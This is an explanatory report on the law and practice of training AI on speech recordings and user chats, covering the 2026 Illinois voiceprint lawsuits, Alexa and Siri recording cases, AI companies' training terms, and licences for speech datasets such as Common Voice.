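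The datasheet also shows that the licence changed between the talks and the clips. The talks came under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. Lubitz and colleagues released the clips under the LGPL, an open-source software licence that allows both, but warned that one tool they had used excludes commercial use. Someone who reads only the datasheet's licence field would miss the conflict.

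### The 2026 lawsuits

In May 2026, seven Illinois residents who work with their voices filed nine proposed class actions in federal court in Chicago against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google and its parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. One of the seven, the podcaster Alison Flowers, is not part of the suits against Amazon and Apple, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Loevy & Loevy. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that musicians had already filed similar suits against Google and two makers of music generators, Suno and Uncharted Labs.

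The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires a written release before a company obtains a voiceprint. They also bring claims under publicity and consumer protection law. They seek damages under five provisions of BIPA, which would total $5,000 per person at the lowest rate. They also want the companies to identify their sources of speech, destroy the voiceprints, and either destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed data.

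#### What the plaintiffs allege

Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) concerns professional recordings. The plaintiffs list television reports by Carol Marin, found in three Chicago archives and on YouTube, and a podcast by Yohance Lacour, found on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and other services. They don't identify a training file that contains either voice. They say Google used Marin's broadcasts, and infer this from the fact that the broadcasts are public, long and well recorded, with one named speaker. They say Google's technical documents describe such recordings as ideal. They add that only Google has the records that would show whether it used the recordings.

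Google has said it trained the speech model behind several of its products on "hundreds of thousands of hours of speech data", without naming the source. The plaintiffs in Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) make a similar complaint about Voicebox, a speech generator that Meta trained on more than 50,000 hours of English.

The plaintiffs suing NVIDIA also name other datasets, including Granary, LibriTTS, Common Voice and Fisher. A Chicago news presenter is unlikely to appear in LibriTTS, which contains audiobooks read by volunteers, or in Fisher, which contains phone calls from 2003. YODAS and YouTube-Commons are more plausible sources, and the plaintiffs could search both because each identifies the YouTube videos it came from. They can't do the same for the 70,000 hours of recordings behind Magpie TTS Flow, NVIDIA's voice cloning model, because according to Loevy & Loevy, NVIDIA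 has not published a full list of sources.

The plaintiffs' most important technical claim is that training extracts voiceprints. For Google, they describe the process roughly like this:

1. Software called a neural audio codec turns a recording into a series of numerical tokens. Google's researchers have written that the tokens capture details such as "speaker characteristics".
2. A model learns to predict those tokens across a huge amount of speech.
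3. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come to contain the features that make each voice distinctive.

The first two steps match Google's published research, although the plaintiffs are only inferring that Google used this method on their recordings. The third is much harder to establish. The plaintiffs point out that Google's product can clone a voice from ten seconds of audio, but a cloning model gets the details of that voice from the sample. The model learns how voices differ during training, but that doesn't mean anyone could recover Marin's voice from its parameters.

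The tokens computed from a particular recording look more like a voiceprint, if they can identify the speaker. NVIDIA has also said that, in training its Magpie models, it used speaker verification software, which compares voiceprints, to help score the speech the models generated. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if NVIDIA ran that software on their recordings, but they have not shown that it did.

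The plaintiffs also argue that the companies know how to ask for consent. Google requires customers who clone a voice to record a statement that begins "I am the owner of this voice". Meta reportedly paid celebrities such as Judi Dench millions of dollars each to use their voices in its assistant. This is good evidence that a company can collect consent, but weaker evidence that it thought it needed consent for training, because copying one known voice is different from learning from a vast number of unnamed ones.

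The terms of service are also disputed. The plaintiffs say YouTube's terms gained an express right to use uploads for machine learning in September 2024. They argue that someone interviewed in a video never accepted those terms, and that an uploader "cannot license to Google rights the uploader does not possess".

#### What the companies answer

MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta asked judges in late July 2026 to dismiss the suits against them. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) gives the main defence: the plaintiffs haven't shown that anyone used their recordings. Apple's lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet". Meta called the plaintiffs' claim incorrect and said that it tells people how it uses their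 data.

Apple's point is serious because if a recording's public availability were enough to support a claim, any podcaster in Illinois could sue any company that trains a speech model. But if speakers had to prove use before a court would order a company to disclose its records, the companies that published least about their data would be the hardest to sue. Whether a judge accepts the plaintiffs' inference could therefore affect how much developers disclose.

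#### What courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether any of the nine suits may go ahead. In August they were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. In October Yelovets listed the questions still open, including whether the data could identify a speaker and where the conduct took place.

Two rulings in other cases help the plaintiffs somewhat. In one, the case over Messenger users' voices, California federal judge Susan Illston reasoned that BIPA applies if a company could identify the speaker, even if it never did. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that the plaintiff had evidence of Meta's systems for linking recordings to accounts. A narrator with no account might find it harder to show that a company could identify them, and the Chicago judges don't have to follow the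 decision.

The other ruling concerns David Greene, a former host at the US public radio network NPR. He is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Google has said the voice belongs to a paid actor. In October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the claims would fail even if the alleged facts were true (Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Google must now answer the claims, but the judge did not find that it had copied Greene's voice.

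### Why developers use public speech

The best argument for training on public speech is that the resulting recognisers work for more people. OpenAI's Whisper paper compared Whisper with a model trained on LibriSpeech. The two made equally few mistakes on LibriSpeech's own clear recordings, but Whisper made about 55% fewer on average across a range of other recordings, including phone calls, meetings and regional accents. LibriSpeech's volunteers read novels into decent microphones, which sounds different from speech on a bad phone line. Recognisers also often work worst for people whose accents the volunteers lacked.

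Public recordings are almost the only source of speech data for some languages. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project used recorded readings of the New Testament to cover more than 1,100 languages. No company is going to pay for a custom corpus for many of them, and requiring a signature from each reader might leave speakers of those languages without dictation or captions. But collecting from the web mostly helps languages that are already well represented there. About two-thirds of Whisper's original training audio, for example, was in English.

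Cost also matters, though how much depends on who is paying. At Common Voice's average contribution per volunteer, a corpus the size of Whisper's original training set would need about 19 million people. At an assumed $20 per recorded hour, paying them would cost $13.6 million, before recruitment and transcription. A university department could not afford that, but a company like NVIDIA could, with revenue of about $216 billion in its 2026 financial year.

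Copyright law also permits some of this work. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access for computer analysis. Others may do the same unless the rights holder objects, for instance through a signal to web crawlers. In June 2025, two US federal judges ruled that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them, though one did not extend this to keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. These exceptions do not settle privacy or voiceprint claims, because they replace only the copyright owner's permission.

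### Why speakers object

People who publish a recording have agreed to let others hear it, but not necessarily to let a company measure their voices or build a product that competes with them. Dorcus, one of the plaintiffs, has narrated more than 200 audiobooks, and NVIDIA promotes Magpie TTS Flow as "ideal for studio dubbing and podcast narration". Even if the model never reproduces her voice, the work of narrators may have helped to build a cheaper substitute for them.

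Speakers also can't use rights they don't know they have. A guest on a small podcast in 2016 is unlikely to learn that the episode is in a corpus, and even less likely to learn that it is in another corpus derived from the first. Many guests won't have the recording that would help them search. An opt-out that depends on speakers noticing protects well-known people with agents and lawyers much better than it protects these guests.

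The case for using public speech is much stronger for recognition than for synthesis. A recogniser's output doesn't contain the speaker's voice, whereas a voice generator could imitate the speaker or take work from them. Training a voice generator also takes less audio. Magpie TTS Flow used about a tenth as many hours as the original Whisper. It would be reasonable to allow carefully documented public speech for recognition while requiring each speaker's agreement for synthesis. This would be hard to enforce because, as LibriTTS shows, recordings used for recognition can easily be reused for synthesis.

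### How far the speech cases apply to web text

Developers of large language models rely on public availability in the same way. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies billions of web pages and offers the copies for download. Developers then filter them to make training data, and the people who wrote the pages usually never find out.

Licence tags on text have almost the same problem. Someone who pastes a newspaper article into a forum with a Creative Commons licence has no more right to license it than the fan had to license the radio series. A person whose illness a relative describes on a public blog is in a similar position to the neighbour. The relative can license the post, but the person who is ill may never have seen it.

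Novelists can't bring the narrators' voiceprint claims, however recognisable their style, because BIPA expressly excludes "writing samples" from its definition of a biometric identifier. Writers usually have a better copyright claim than narrators do, because they often own their words, while narrators seldom own the recording. A court victory for the narrators would therefore give writers little direct help, and the fair use rulings on books have little bearing on the narrators' biometric claims.

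Writers have also had better evidence than Marin and Lacour. Three authors are suing NVIDIA over Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books, in a case that Loevy & Loevy cite. Books3 circulated publicly, so authors could search it for their own titles. Marin and Lacour have no comparable list for Google's speech data, so they must argue from the kind of recordings Google would have wanted.

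Developers can also transcribe speech and train a model on the text. In April 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos and had trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. Transcripts don't contain the sound of the speaker's voice, so a voiceprint claim against a language model trained on them would probably fail. The speaker's stories and opinions are still in the training data, but they may be harder to trace without the voice.

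## Collecting speech and chats from users of a product

A company that collects speech through its own product usually knows which account each recording came from, so it could ask the account holder for permission to train on it. Most companies ask through terms of service, which people accept at sign-up, and settings, which they can change later. Many people never open the settings, so how much data the company gets depends largely on the default.

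Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, so leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count. A company that turns training on by default in Europe therefore needs another legal basis. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google relies on legitimate interest to improve its models with European users' chats, which it uses unless users turn a setting off. It relies on consent to use their audio, and the audio setting is off by default.

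### Alexa and Siri

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to Alexa recordings, type out what they heard and feed corrections back into the software. Some reviewed 1,000 clips in a shift. In July The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors did similar work on Siri recordings and regularly heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex. Siri had often started recording by accident. Both companies had told users that they used recordings to improve their assistants, but had not said plainly that other people would listen to them.

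Amazon responded that August by letting users opt out of human review. Apple suspended its reviews, apologised, and said it would resume them only with recordings from users who opted in. It also stopped keeping Siri audio by default, though it continued to use computer-generated transcripts. Unlike Amazon's opt-out, Apple's change protected people who never touched their settings.

In a settlement that became public in January 2025, Apple later agreed to pay $95 million to end a class action over accidental Siri recordings. Owners could claim up to $20 each for as many as five devices. They had to swear that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation, and they could offer little other evidence without access to Apple's records. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement did not resolve whether users had consented.

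### The case over children's recordings

In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of breaking its promise to delete Alexa recordings when users asked. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.

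Amazon said it kept the recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC pointed out that children speak differently from adults, which made the recordings especially valuable for training. Amazon responded to the settlement by saying that it required verified parental consent for its children's service and let parents decide whether it kept recordings. That doesn't address the complaint about transcripts, because they remained in databases that parents couldn't see.

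A federal court approved the settlement that July. According to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon had to delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them. It also had to explain its retention practices to users. The FTC said Amazon also could not use voice data to create or improve any data product after a customer had told it to delete that data.

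The penalty came to roughly $31 for each child's profile. Neither agency announced a requirement that Amazon delete or retrain the software it had already improved with the recordings.

### Companies that removed a choice

Until March 2025, owners of some Echo models in the United States could stop Amazon from receiving their voice recordings. The speaker turned each request into text and sent only the text. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March, saying that Alexa's new AI features needed the processing power of its servers and that very few customers had used it. Owners could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but doing so disabled Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking.

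This made Amazon's practice harder to check. An owner with technical skills could have tested the old setting by measuring how much data the speaker sent, because audio is far larger than text. Testing whether Amazon deletes a recording after use requires access to the company's servers.

Meta removed a similar choice from its smart glasses a month later. MacRumors (2025) reported that owners could no longer stop Meta from storing their voice recordings, though they could delete recordings afterwards or turn off the "Hey Meta" voice command. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) allows the company to keep recordings and transcripts for up to a year and use both for training. Meta deletes accidental recordings within 90 days of detecting them.

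Deleting a recording stops further use, but it does not undo any use that Meta's reviewers or software have already made of it. Meta also collects background sound, which can include people who have no account and cannot delete the recording. It changes the pitch of recordings before reviewers hear them, which disguises voices but does not remove names or addresses that someone says aloud.

### Other people on the call

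Meeting software regularly records people who never accepted its terms. In August 2025 a man with no Otter.ai account sued the company after its tool, which joins video calls and transcribes them, transcribed a call he was on. The litigation includes the claim that Otter trained its software on these conversations (Ruehr, *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*).

Participants can at least see Otter's tool in the list of people on the call. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reviews a suit against Granola, another notetaker. Granola allegedly captures sound directly from its customer's microphone and speakers, and advertises that nobody else will know. It can notify other participants, but only if the customer switches this on. On some plans, it also allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models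 unless the customer opts out. The other participants can't opt out because they have no account.

US federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one person on the call consents. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The plaintiff suing Granola argues that the customer's consent doesn't protect the company even under federal law, because the one-party consent rule excludes recordings made to commit another unlawful act.

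Training can also change a software supplier's legal position. If a restaurant records its own calls with a machine, the machine's supplier is arguably just providing a tool. A supplier that can use the calls to improve its own product looks more like an outsider listening in. According to the law firm Duane Morris, Judge Illston accepted that reasoning in August 2025 and let claims proceed against ConverseNow, whose software takes phone orders for Domino's. She looked at what the supplier was capable of doing with the calls, so a supplier that wants to avoid this problem should give up the ability to reuse them, both in its contract and in its systems.

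A similar suit concerns SoundHound, whose software answered a customer's call to a Chipotle restaurant. The caller heard that the call would be recorded, but she says nobody told her that a second company would receive her words and use them to improve its AI. Bleicher and Landis report that she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company uses conversations for its own purposes.

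In July 2026 a federal court dismissed a suit over Google's use of Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They also couldn't seek an order against the features, since they could turn them off themselves. The ruling suggests that an off switch can help a company in court even if few people use it. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

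#### The Messenger ruling

Illston is also the judge in the Messenger voiceprint case, where she focused on whether Meta could identify the speaker. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she ruled in May 2026 and unsealed the decision in June. She denied Meta summary judgment, which would have given it a win without a trial, but she did not find the company liable.

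Meta argued that it had no voiceprint of the plaintiff because it had never asked her to register a voice sample under her name. Illston rejected this, but Barnes & Thornburg note that she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. Companies that keep recordings alongside account details therefore still don't know whether those recordings count as voiceprints.

Meta's own wording helped the plaintiff bring the case. According to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, her complaint quoted a 2023 privacy policy under which voice recordings "may be used to identify you". Lawyers often draft policies broadly to cover future uses, but plaintiffs have quoted such language against both Meta and SoundHound.

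### What AI companies' terms allow

The companies that train the largest models collect chats in much the same way. The table compares their consumer terms as of December 2026, but for Meta it covers only the terms for the AI glasses.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Meta (AI glasses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training default | On, with a choice at sign-up | On | On for adults | On |
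| How long the company keeps data | Up to 5 years in training systems if the setting is on; deleted chats leave storage within 30 days | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; clips from live voice conversations for 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours if the setting is off; chats seen by reviewers for up to 3 years | Up to 1 year |
| Audio and transcript | No training on dictation audio; the transcript follows the main setting | Audio needs a separate opt-in; the transcript follows the main setting | Audio needs a separate opt-in; the transcript follows the main setting | Both used for training |
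| Effect of opting out on earlier data | Stored chats stay out of future training; runs already under way keep them | The promise covers new chats; shared clips already separated from the account may stay in use | The promise covers future chats; reviewed chats stay for up to 3 years | No opt-out from storage; deleting a recording stops further use |
| Business accounts excluded | Yes | Yes, unless the organisation opts in | Work and school accounts may have different terms | Not stated |

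Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treat the sound of a voice as more sensitive than the words. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, users who keep the default settings contribute transcripts but not audio. Anthropic deletes dictation recordings once it has transcribed them, according to its *What personal data is collected when using dictation*. For its two-way voice mode, Anthropic says it saves transcripts, but its help page gives no retention period for the audio. Meta makes the same distinction on its Quest headsets, though not on its glasses. On the headsets, it uses audio to improve its products only if a setting allows it, but uses transcripts either way.

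Turning on Google's audio setting lets Google use recordings already stored in the account as well as new ones, but turning it off affects only future recordings. Someone who turns it on for a day and then changes their mind could therefore let Google use months of earlier speech.

Users can also contribute chats while the main setting is off. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer. When someone sends feedback, Google may use up to 24 hours of their earlier chats, and Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years. To train models that detect misuse, Anthropic may also use chats that its safety software flags. People who complain about a bad answer probably don't expect to be contributing the whole conversation.

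Meta's terms for typed chats have depended on where the user lives. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (November 2024) found that only users in Europe and Brazil could opt out of training, though anyone could delete chats to keep them out of future training. Even after a successful objection, Meta may still use a person's information if it appears in someone else's public photo or post, according to the form *Object to your information being used for AI at Meta*. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook now also records what other people tell its AI about a user.

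### When the terms change

Until August 2025, Anthropic generally trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. Anthropic still gave new users a choice at sign-up, but *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*, in Tom's Guide, reported that the training option was on by default.

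Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users, through a pop-up, until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide whether their data could be used for training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The pop-up is better evidence of consent than a line in a privacy policy, because every user who continued had to respond to a screen about training. It is weaker evidence than an empty box that users had to tick themselves, because people often press "Accept" just to get back to what they were doing.

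The new terms applied to each user from the day they accepted them. Someone who accepted on 1 September 2025 could have a chat enter the training data weeks before someone who waited until October. The terms also covered old chats that users resumed, so a conversation from 2024 could become eligible because its owner asked one more question in November 2025. Its creation date alone wouldn't show that.

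Outsiders can at least look up when Anthropic's policies changed, because its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists each version with its effective date. The page also records that the company moved this change from 28 September to 8 October. Changes by the French developer Mistral are harder to date. In *Are my voice messages private?*, Mistral promised not to train on voice messages by default. In a later page, *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?*, it reserved the right to do so for its free, paid individual and student plans. Mistral marked both pages "Updated over 3 weeks ago", so a user can't tell from them which policy applied on a particular day.

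### Proving that a chat was eligible

A settings page shows only the user's present choice. Suppose a Claude user has training switched on, then opts out after Anthropic has collected a chat but before a new model uses it. The dates, all in 2026, might be:

- 10 March: the user finishes the chat.
- 20 March: the lab copies it into a dataset.
- 25 March: training run A starts, using that dataset.
- 2 April: the user turns training off.
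- 15 April: training run B starts.

Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* allows run A to keep the chat because the run started before the opt-out, even if training doesn't reach the chat until 20 April. It requires run B to leave the chat out, even though the user allowed training when the lab collected it. Removing the chat from the model that run A produces would be a separate and much harder task.

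The same dates could lead to a different result at OpenAI or Google. Both promise to exclude new chats after an opt-out but, unlike Anthropic, neither promises to stop using stored ones. A March chat might therefore still go into run B, unless the user deleted it or had a stronger right under local law.

To show that it followed its terms, the lab needs an entry for each chat and each run. For this user the two entries might look like this:

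| Field | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat code | 7F31 | 7F31 |
| Last message | 10 March, 14:05 | 10 March, 14:05 |
| Account type | Consumer | Consumer |
| Terms in force | Version of 12 January 2026 | Version of 12 January 2026 |
| Date the user accepted the terms | 3 February | 3 February |
| Training setting | On since 3 February | Off since 2 April, 09:12 |
| Deleted or incognito | No | No |
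| Time of check | 25 March, 08:00 | 15 April, 08:00 |
| Start of run | 25 March, 09:00 | 15 April, 09:00 |
| Decision | Include | Exclude |

The most important fields are the setting and the time of the check. If the lab reused its March dataset for run B without checking again, it would breach its own terms by training on the chat, even though its records from 20 March would correctly show that the user had agreed. For spoken chats, a company with separate audio and transcript settings would need an entry for each setting.

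The lab should also define when a run starts. Preparing a dataset can take weeks, and a lab that froze its data on 20 March might argue that run B had already started when the user opted out. Most users would think training begins when the model starts learning from the data. Recording both dates would let an auditor see which definition the lab used.

De-identification makes these checks harder. Anthropic keeps chats in its training systems in de-identified form, yet promises to stop using a user's stored chats after they opt out. To do both, it presumably needs a code that links each chat to an account. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps the reviewed copies even if the user deletes the originals. Cutting the link protects users' privacy from reviewers, but the company can't find their chats later. A lab could instead keep the code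 in a separate system that reviewers can't open.

Users need their own evidence of when they opted out. Meta states on its objection form that it will send a confirmation by email, which gives the user a dated record that Meta can't alter without the user knowing. Other labs could easily send one whenever someone changes a training setting. An auditor could then compare a sample of those emails with the lab's log.

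The auditor would still have to compare the log with the files run B actually read. OpenAI says it logs all access to user content, but a record of who opened a chat doesn't show whether a model trained on it. A log of parents' deletion requests also wouldn't have exposed the problem at Amazon, where the transcripts allegedly remained in other databases.

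## Licences and download terms

The transcripts that Amazon allegedly failed to delete were on its own servers, but a custodian that shares a corpus must control copies on other people's computers. Its two main legal tools are copyright licences and contracts. A licence can apply to anyone who copies the data, because copying without permission is generally unlawful, while a contract binds only the people or organisations that agreed to it.

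A US appeals court explained the difference between copyright and contract in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Zeidenberg bought telephone listings on a CD-ROM and sold access to them online, although the licence in the box limited buyers to non-commercial use. The court assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings but enforced the licence against him as a contract. It added that the licence wouldn't affect someone who found a copy on the street.

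The table applies this distinction to the main instruments for speech.

| Instrument | Who can be held to it | Does it bind someone with a third-party copy? | What it covers on trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Data Consortium agreement | The organisation that signed | No, though copyright might | Commercial development, mostly for companies that joined |
| Creative Commons licence | Anyone who needs copyright permission | Yes | Nothing specific |
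| CC0 | Nobody | No | Nothing |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Recipients who accept it | Only through copyright | Benefits from using the data must return to Māori |
| Mozilla Data Collective terms | The account holder | No | Labelling and content of outputs |

### Signed agreements

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes Switchboard and Fisher, puts every corpus under a user agreement. LDC's *Licensing* explains that a membership agreement usually covers members, while non-members sign a separate one. Some corpora also have a special agreement that everyone must sign and that overrides the general ones. A custodian that has made an unusual promise to its speakers can therefore write it into such an agreement. UGAkan's custodian gave up that option by choosing a standard Creative Commons licence.

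Non-profit members, government members and all non-members may use LDC data only for non-commercial linguistic research and education. Companies may develop commercial technology with data they received while they were members. The LDC warns that non-members can't test a commercial product on its data, so a lab that only wanted to measure a commercial recogniser's accuracy on Fisher would still need to join.

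These agreements can leave a company free to share the models it trains. In the GitHub thread *spaCy en_core_web model commercial license*, Desikph asked about models that come with spaCy, an open-source text-processing library. The reply was that the developers had bought a commercial licence to OntoNotes, an annotated LDC corpus, and could license the trained models permissively, but could not distribute the corpus itself or anything "that allows reliable recovery of that data". That condition would matter for a speech generator that could reproduce its training recordings.

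If a student uploads an LDC corpus to a public website, the LDC can pursue the university that signed the agreement. Someone who downloads that copy has not signed an agreement, so the LDC would have to rely on any copyright in the recordings to pursue them. The LDC also knows from its signed agreements who has licensed each corpus. When it announced in February 2024 that it had withdrawn four corpora from its catalogue, it could write to every organisation that had licensed them.

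### Creative Commons licences and CC0

A Creative Commons licence needs no signature. Under version 4.0, the original licensor automatically offers the same terms to everyone who receives the material, even if the copy has passed through several websites. Someone who breaks the terms loses the licence, but gets it back if they fix the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

But the licence's conditions apply only to people who need copyright permission. If a court finds that a developer's training is fair use, or if an EU exception covers it, the developer doesn't have to follow those conditions.

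Even where the licence does apply, its effect on models is unclear. Chandrasekhar, in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, points out that nobody knows how a duty to credit the source should apply to a model trained on the work. The effect of share-alike terms, which require people who adapt a work to release the result under the same licence, is similarly unclear. A company that trained a voice generator on share-alike recordings might have to release the model under the same licence, or the speech it produces, or neither.

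CC0 avoids these questions by setting no conditions.

### Licences written by communities

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence because it didn't want to choose between keeping its recordings private and giving them to large technology companies. In 2018 it ran a campaign in which Māori speakers recorded more than 300 hours of labelled speech in about ten days. Lionbridge, an American language services company, later offered to pay for speech by the hour, but Te Hiku Media turned the offer down.

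Kaitiakitanga means something close to guardianship. Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It gives access to projects that respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers agreed to and return any benefits to Māori.

The licence's main strength is that Te Hiku decides who gets the data. If a recording leaks, Te Hiku can rely on any copyright in it, but copyright doesn't protect a community's collective interest in its language. The duty to return benefits could apply to a company that sells a trained model, though the parties could easily disagree about how much of the model's value came from the recordings. There is no reported court decision on the point.

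The Nwulite Obodo licence (NOODL), from the University of Pretoria, is more specific about benefits. According to Chandrasekhar, it gives people in developing countries royalty-free access to African language data on ordinary share-alike terms. Those in richer countries have stronger share-alike duties and must offer something in return, such as money, a partnership or know-how. Such tailoring makes datasets harder to combine. Someone who merges two corpora under different share-alike licences may find that each licence requires the merged corpus to be released under that same licence.

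### Why Mozilla moved Common Voice

Mozilla still releases the Common Voice corpus under CC0, but it has added a contract. In 2025 it announced a new platform in Common Voice's *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective*. It explained that communities had been asking for eight years for licences other than CC0 and for a way to share datasets they had collected elsewhere.

The rise of generative AI gave some contributors another reason to want a choice. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports that some began asking who benefits when a few powerful AI companies absorb open datasets, while others were still happy with full openness.

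This explains why Mozilla built the platform, but not why Common Voice had to move there. Common Voice's entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's register of open projects gives a more direct reason. It mentions keeping a list of downloaders for the "right to be forgotten" and reducing the number of mirrors (copies hosted elsewhere). A list of downloaders helps a custodian meet the GDPR's duty to tell recipients when data has been erased.

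Since October 2025, the Mozilla Foundation has distributed Common Voice only through the Mozilla Data Collective. Developers must create an account and accept its terms, and researchers who need a particular older version may have to ask for it. Mozilla's *common_voice_13_0* page on Hugging Face now contains only a notice about the move.

Common Voice's licence has stayed the same but its download arrangements have changed, although the Open Source Initiative talk describes the dataset as continuing "unchanged". Under the old arrangement, the Common Voice page on Hugging Face already required people in 2024 to share their contact details and promise not to identify speakers.

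### The terms for downloaders

The September 2025 terms for data users from Mozilla Data Collective (2025) treat each dataset's licence as an agreement between the downloader and the data's supplier. They also add Mozilla's own rules, including an appendix that applies in addition to every licence. The dataset's licence overrides some of these rules but not others.

| Rule | Does the dataset's licence override it? | Effect on CC0 recordings |
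|---|---|---|
| No attempt to identify speakers | No | Binds the account holder |
| No mirroring, in the main terms | Yes, if it expressly permits mirroring | CC0 probably lifts the ban |
| No mirroring or redistribution, in the appendix | No | Conflicts with the main terms |
| Deletion of copies on termination | Yes | The downloader can argue that CC0 lets them keep the data |
| Outputs must be labelled as machine-generated and contain no personal data | No | Binds the account holder, but its scope is unclear |

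The rule on outputs covers synthetic data, derived datasets and "model outputs generated using the Dataset". If the last phrase includes everything produced by a model trained on the data, a dictation app trained on Common Voice would break the rule whenever it typed a patient's name. Mozilla probably meant only to stop people from publishing personal details in synthetic datasets, but a careful company would want Mozilla to confirm this in writing.

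Mozilla can terminate an account for breach, to comply with the law or to protect the platform. The downloader must then delete its copies of the datasets, subject to their licences. This deletion rule doesn't mention models already trained on the datasets. The terms also don't expressly require a downloader in good standing to delete one speaker's clips when that speaker withdraws.

### Whether a contract can restrict CC0 data

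Mozilla's March 2026 English release contains about 3,766 hours of speech from 99,724 speakers. Suppose a student accepts Mozilla's terms, downloads the release and uploads it to another website. A company then trains a model on the student's copy.

Mozilla could close the student's account and claim damages for breach of contract. It would point to the ban in the appendix and to the release page, where Common Voice (2026) states, "It is forbidden to re-host or re-share this dataset". The student would answer that the main terms allow mirroring if the licence permits it, and that CC0 is expressly meant to let people redistribute a work for any purpose. Courts often read unclear terms against whoever wrote them, which would help the student.

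The release page is also weakly worded, since it presents the ban on identifying speakers as a term people accept by downloading but only labels re-hosting as forbidden. A Common Voice (2025) page for spontaneous speech has better wording: "You agree that you will not re-host or re-share this dataset". Mozilla could easily use that sentence for every release.

A US court might refuse to enforce the mirroring ban even if the student had clearly accepted it. In 2022 an appeals court rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own copyright in the songs, and the court held that federal copyright law overrode its attempt to control copying by contract. In 2024 a California federal judge used related reasoning to dismiss claims by the social network X over scraping of its users' public posts. The *ProCD* court reached the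 opposite conclusion, so the outcome could depend on which court hears the case. Copyright law is less likely to override Mozilla's ban on identifying speakers, because that ban concerns their privacy, not copying.

The company has a much simpler defence than the student because it never accepted Mozilla's terms, and CC0 waives the copyright Mozilla might otherwise have enforced. Neither the terms nor copyright prevents it from keeping the recordings and training on them. Privacy law still applies wherever the company got the file, so it could need an exception to the EU's ban on biometric identification if it tried to identify a European speaker.

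Public copies of this kind already exist. Around June 2025, the Hugging Face user fsicoli shared an earlier release as *common_voice_22_0*, tagged CC0. Around December, another user, mort666, duplicated that copy as *cv_corpus_v22* instead of downloading one from Mozilla. The first upload came before Mozilla's new terms, and making the second didn't require accepting them, so neither is evidence of a breach. But people who download from either page won't appear on Mozilla's list.

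The safest course for a lab is to download Common Voice from Mozilla and follow the stricter reading of the terms. This barely restricts the lab, since it can train on the recordings without republishing them. A ban on copies would be a bigger problem for a university that wants to archive the exact data behind an experiment.

### Providers must enforce their own licences

An organisation that uploads a dataset to Mozilla Data Collective chooses the licence and is responsible for enforcing it. Under the platform's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), the provider can seek recourse for a breach only from the downloader. The provider must promptly tell Mozilla about a suspected breach. Mozilla may then take action against the downloader's account, but it has no duty to monitor or pursue downloaders.

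To enforce its licence, a small language group would have to notice that a company on another continent had used its recordings, prove where they came from and pay for a lawyer. A large publisher might manage this, but a few volunteers recording an endangered language probably couldn't.

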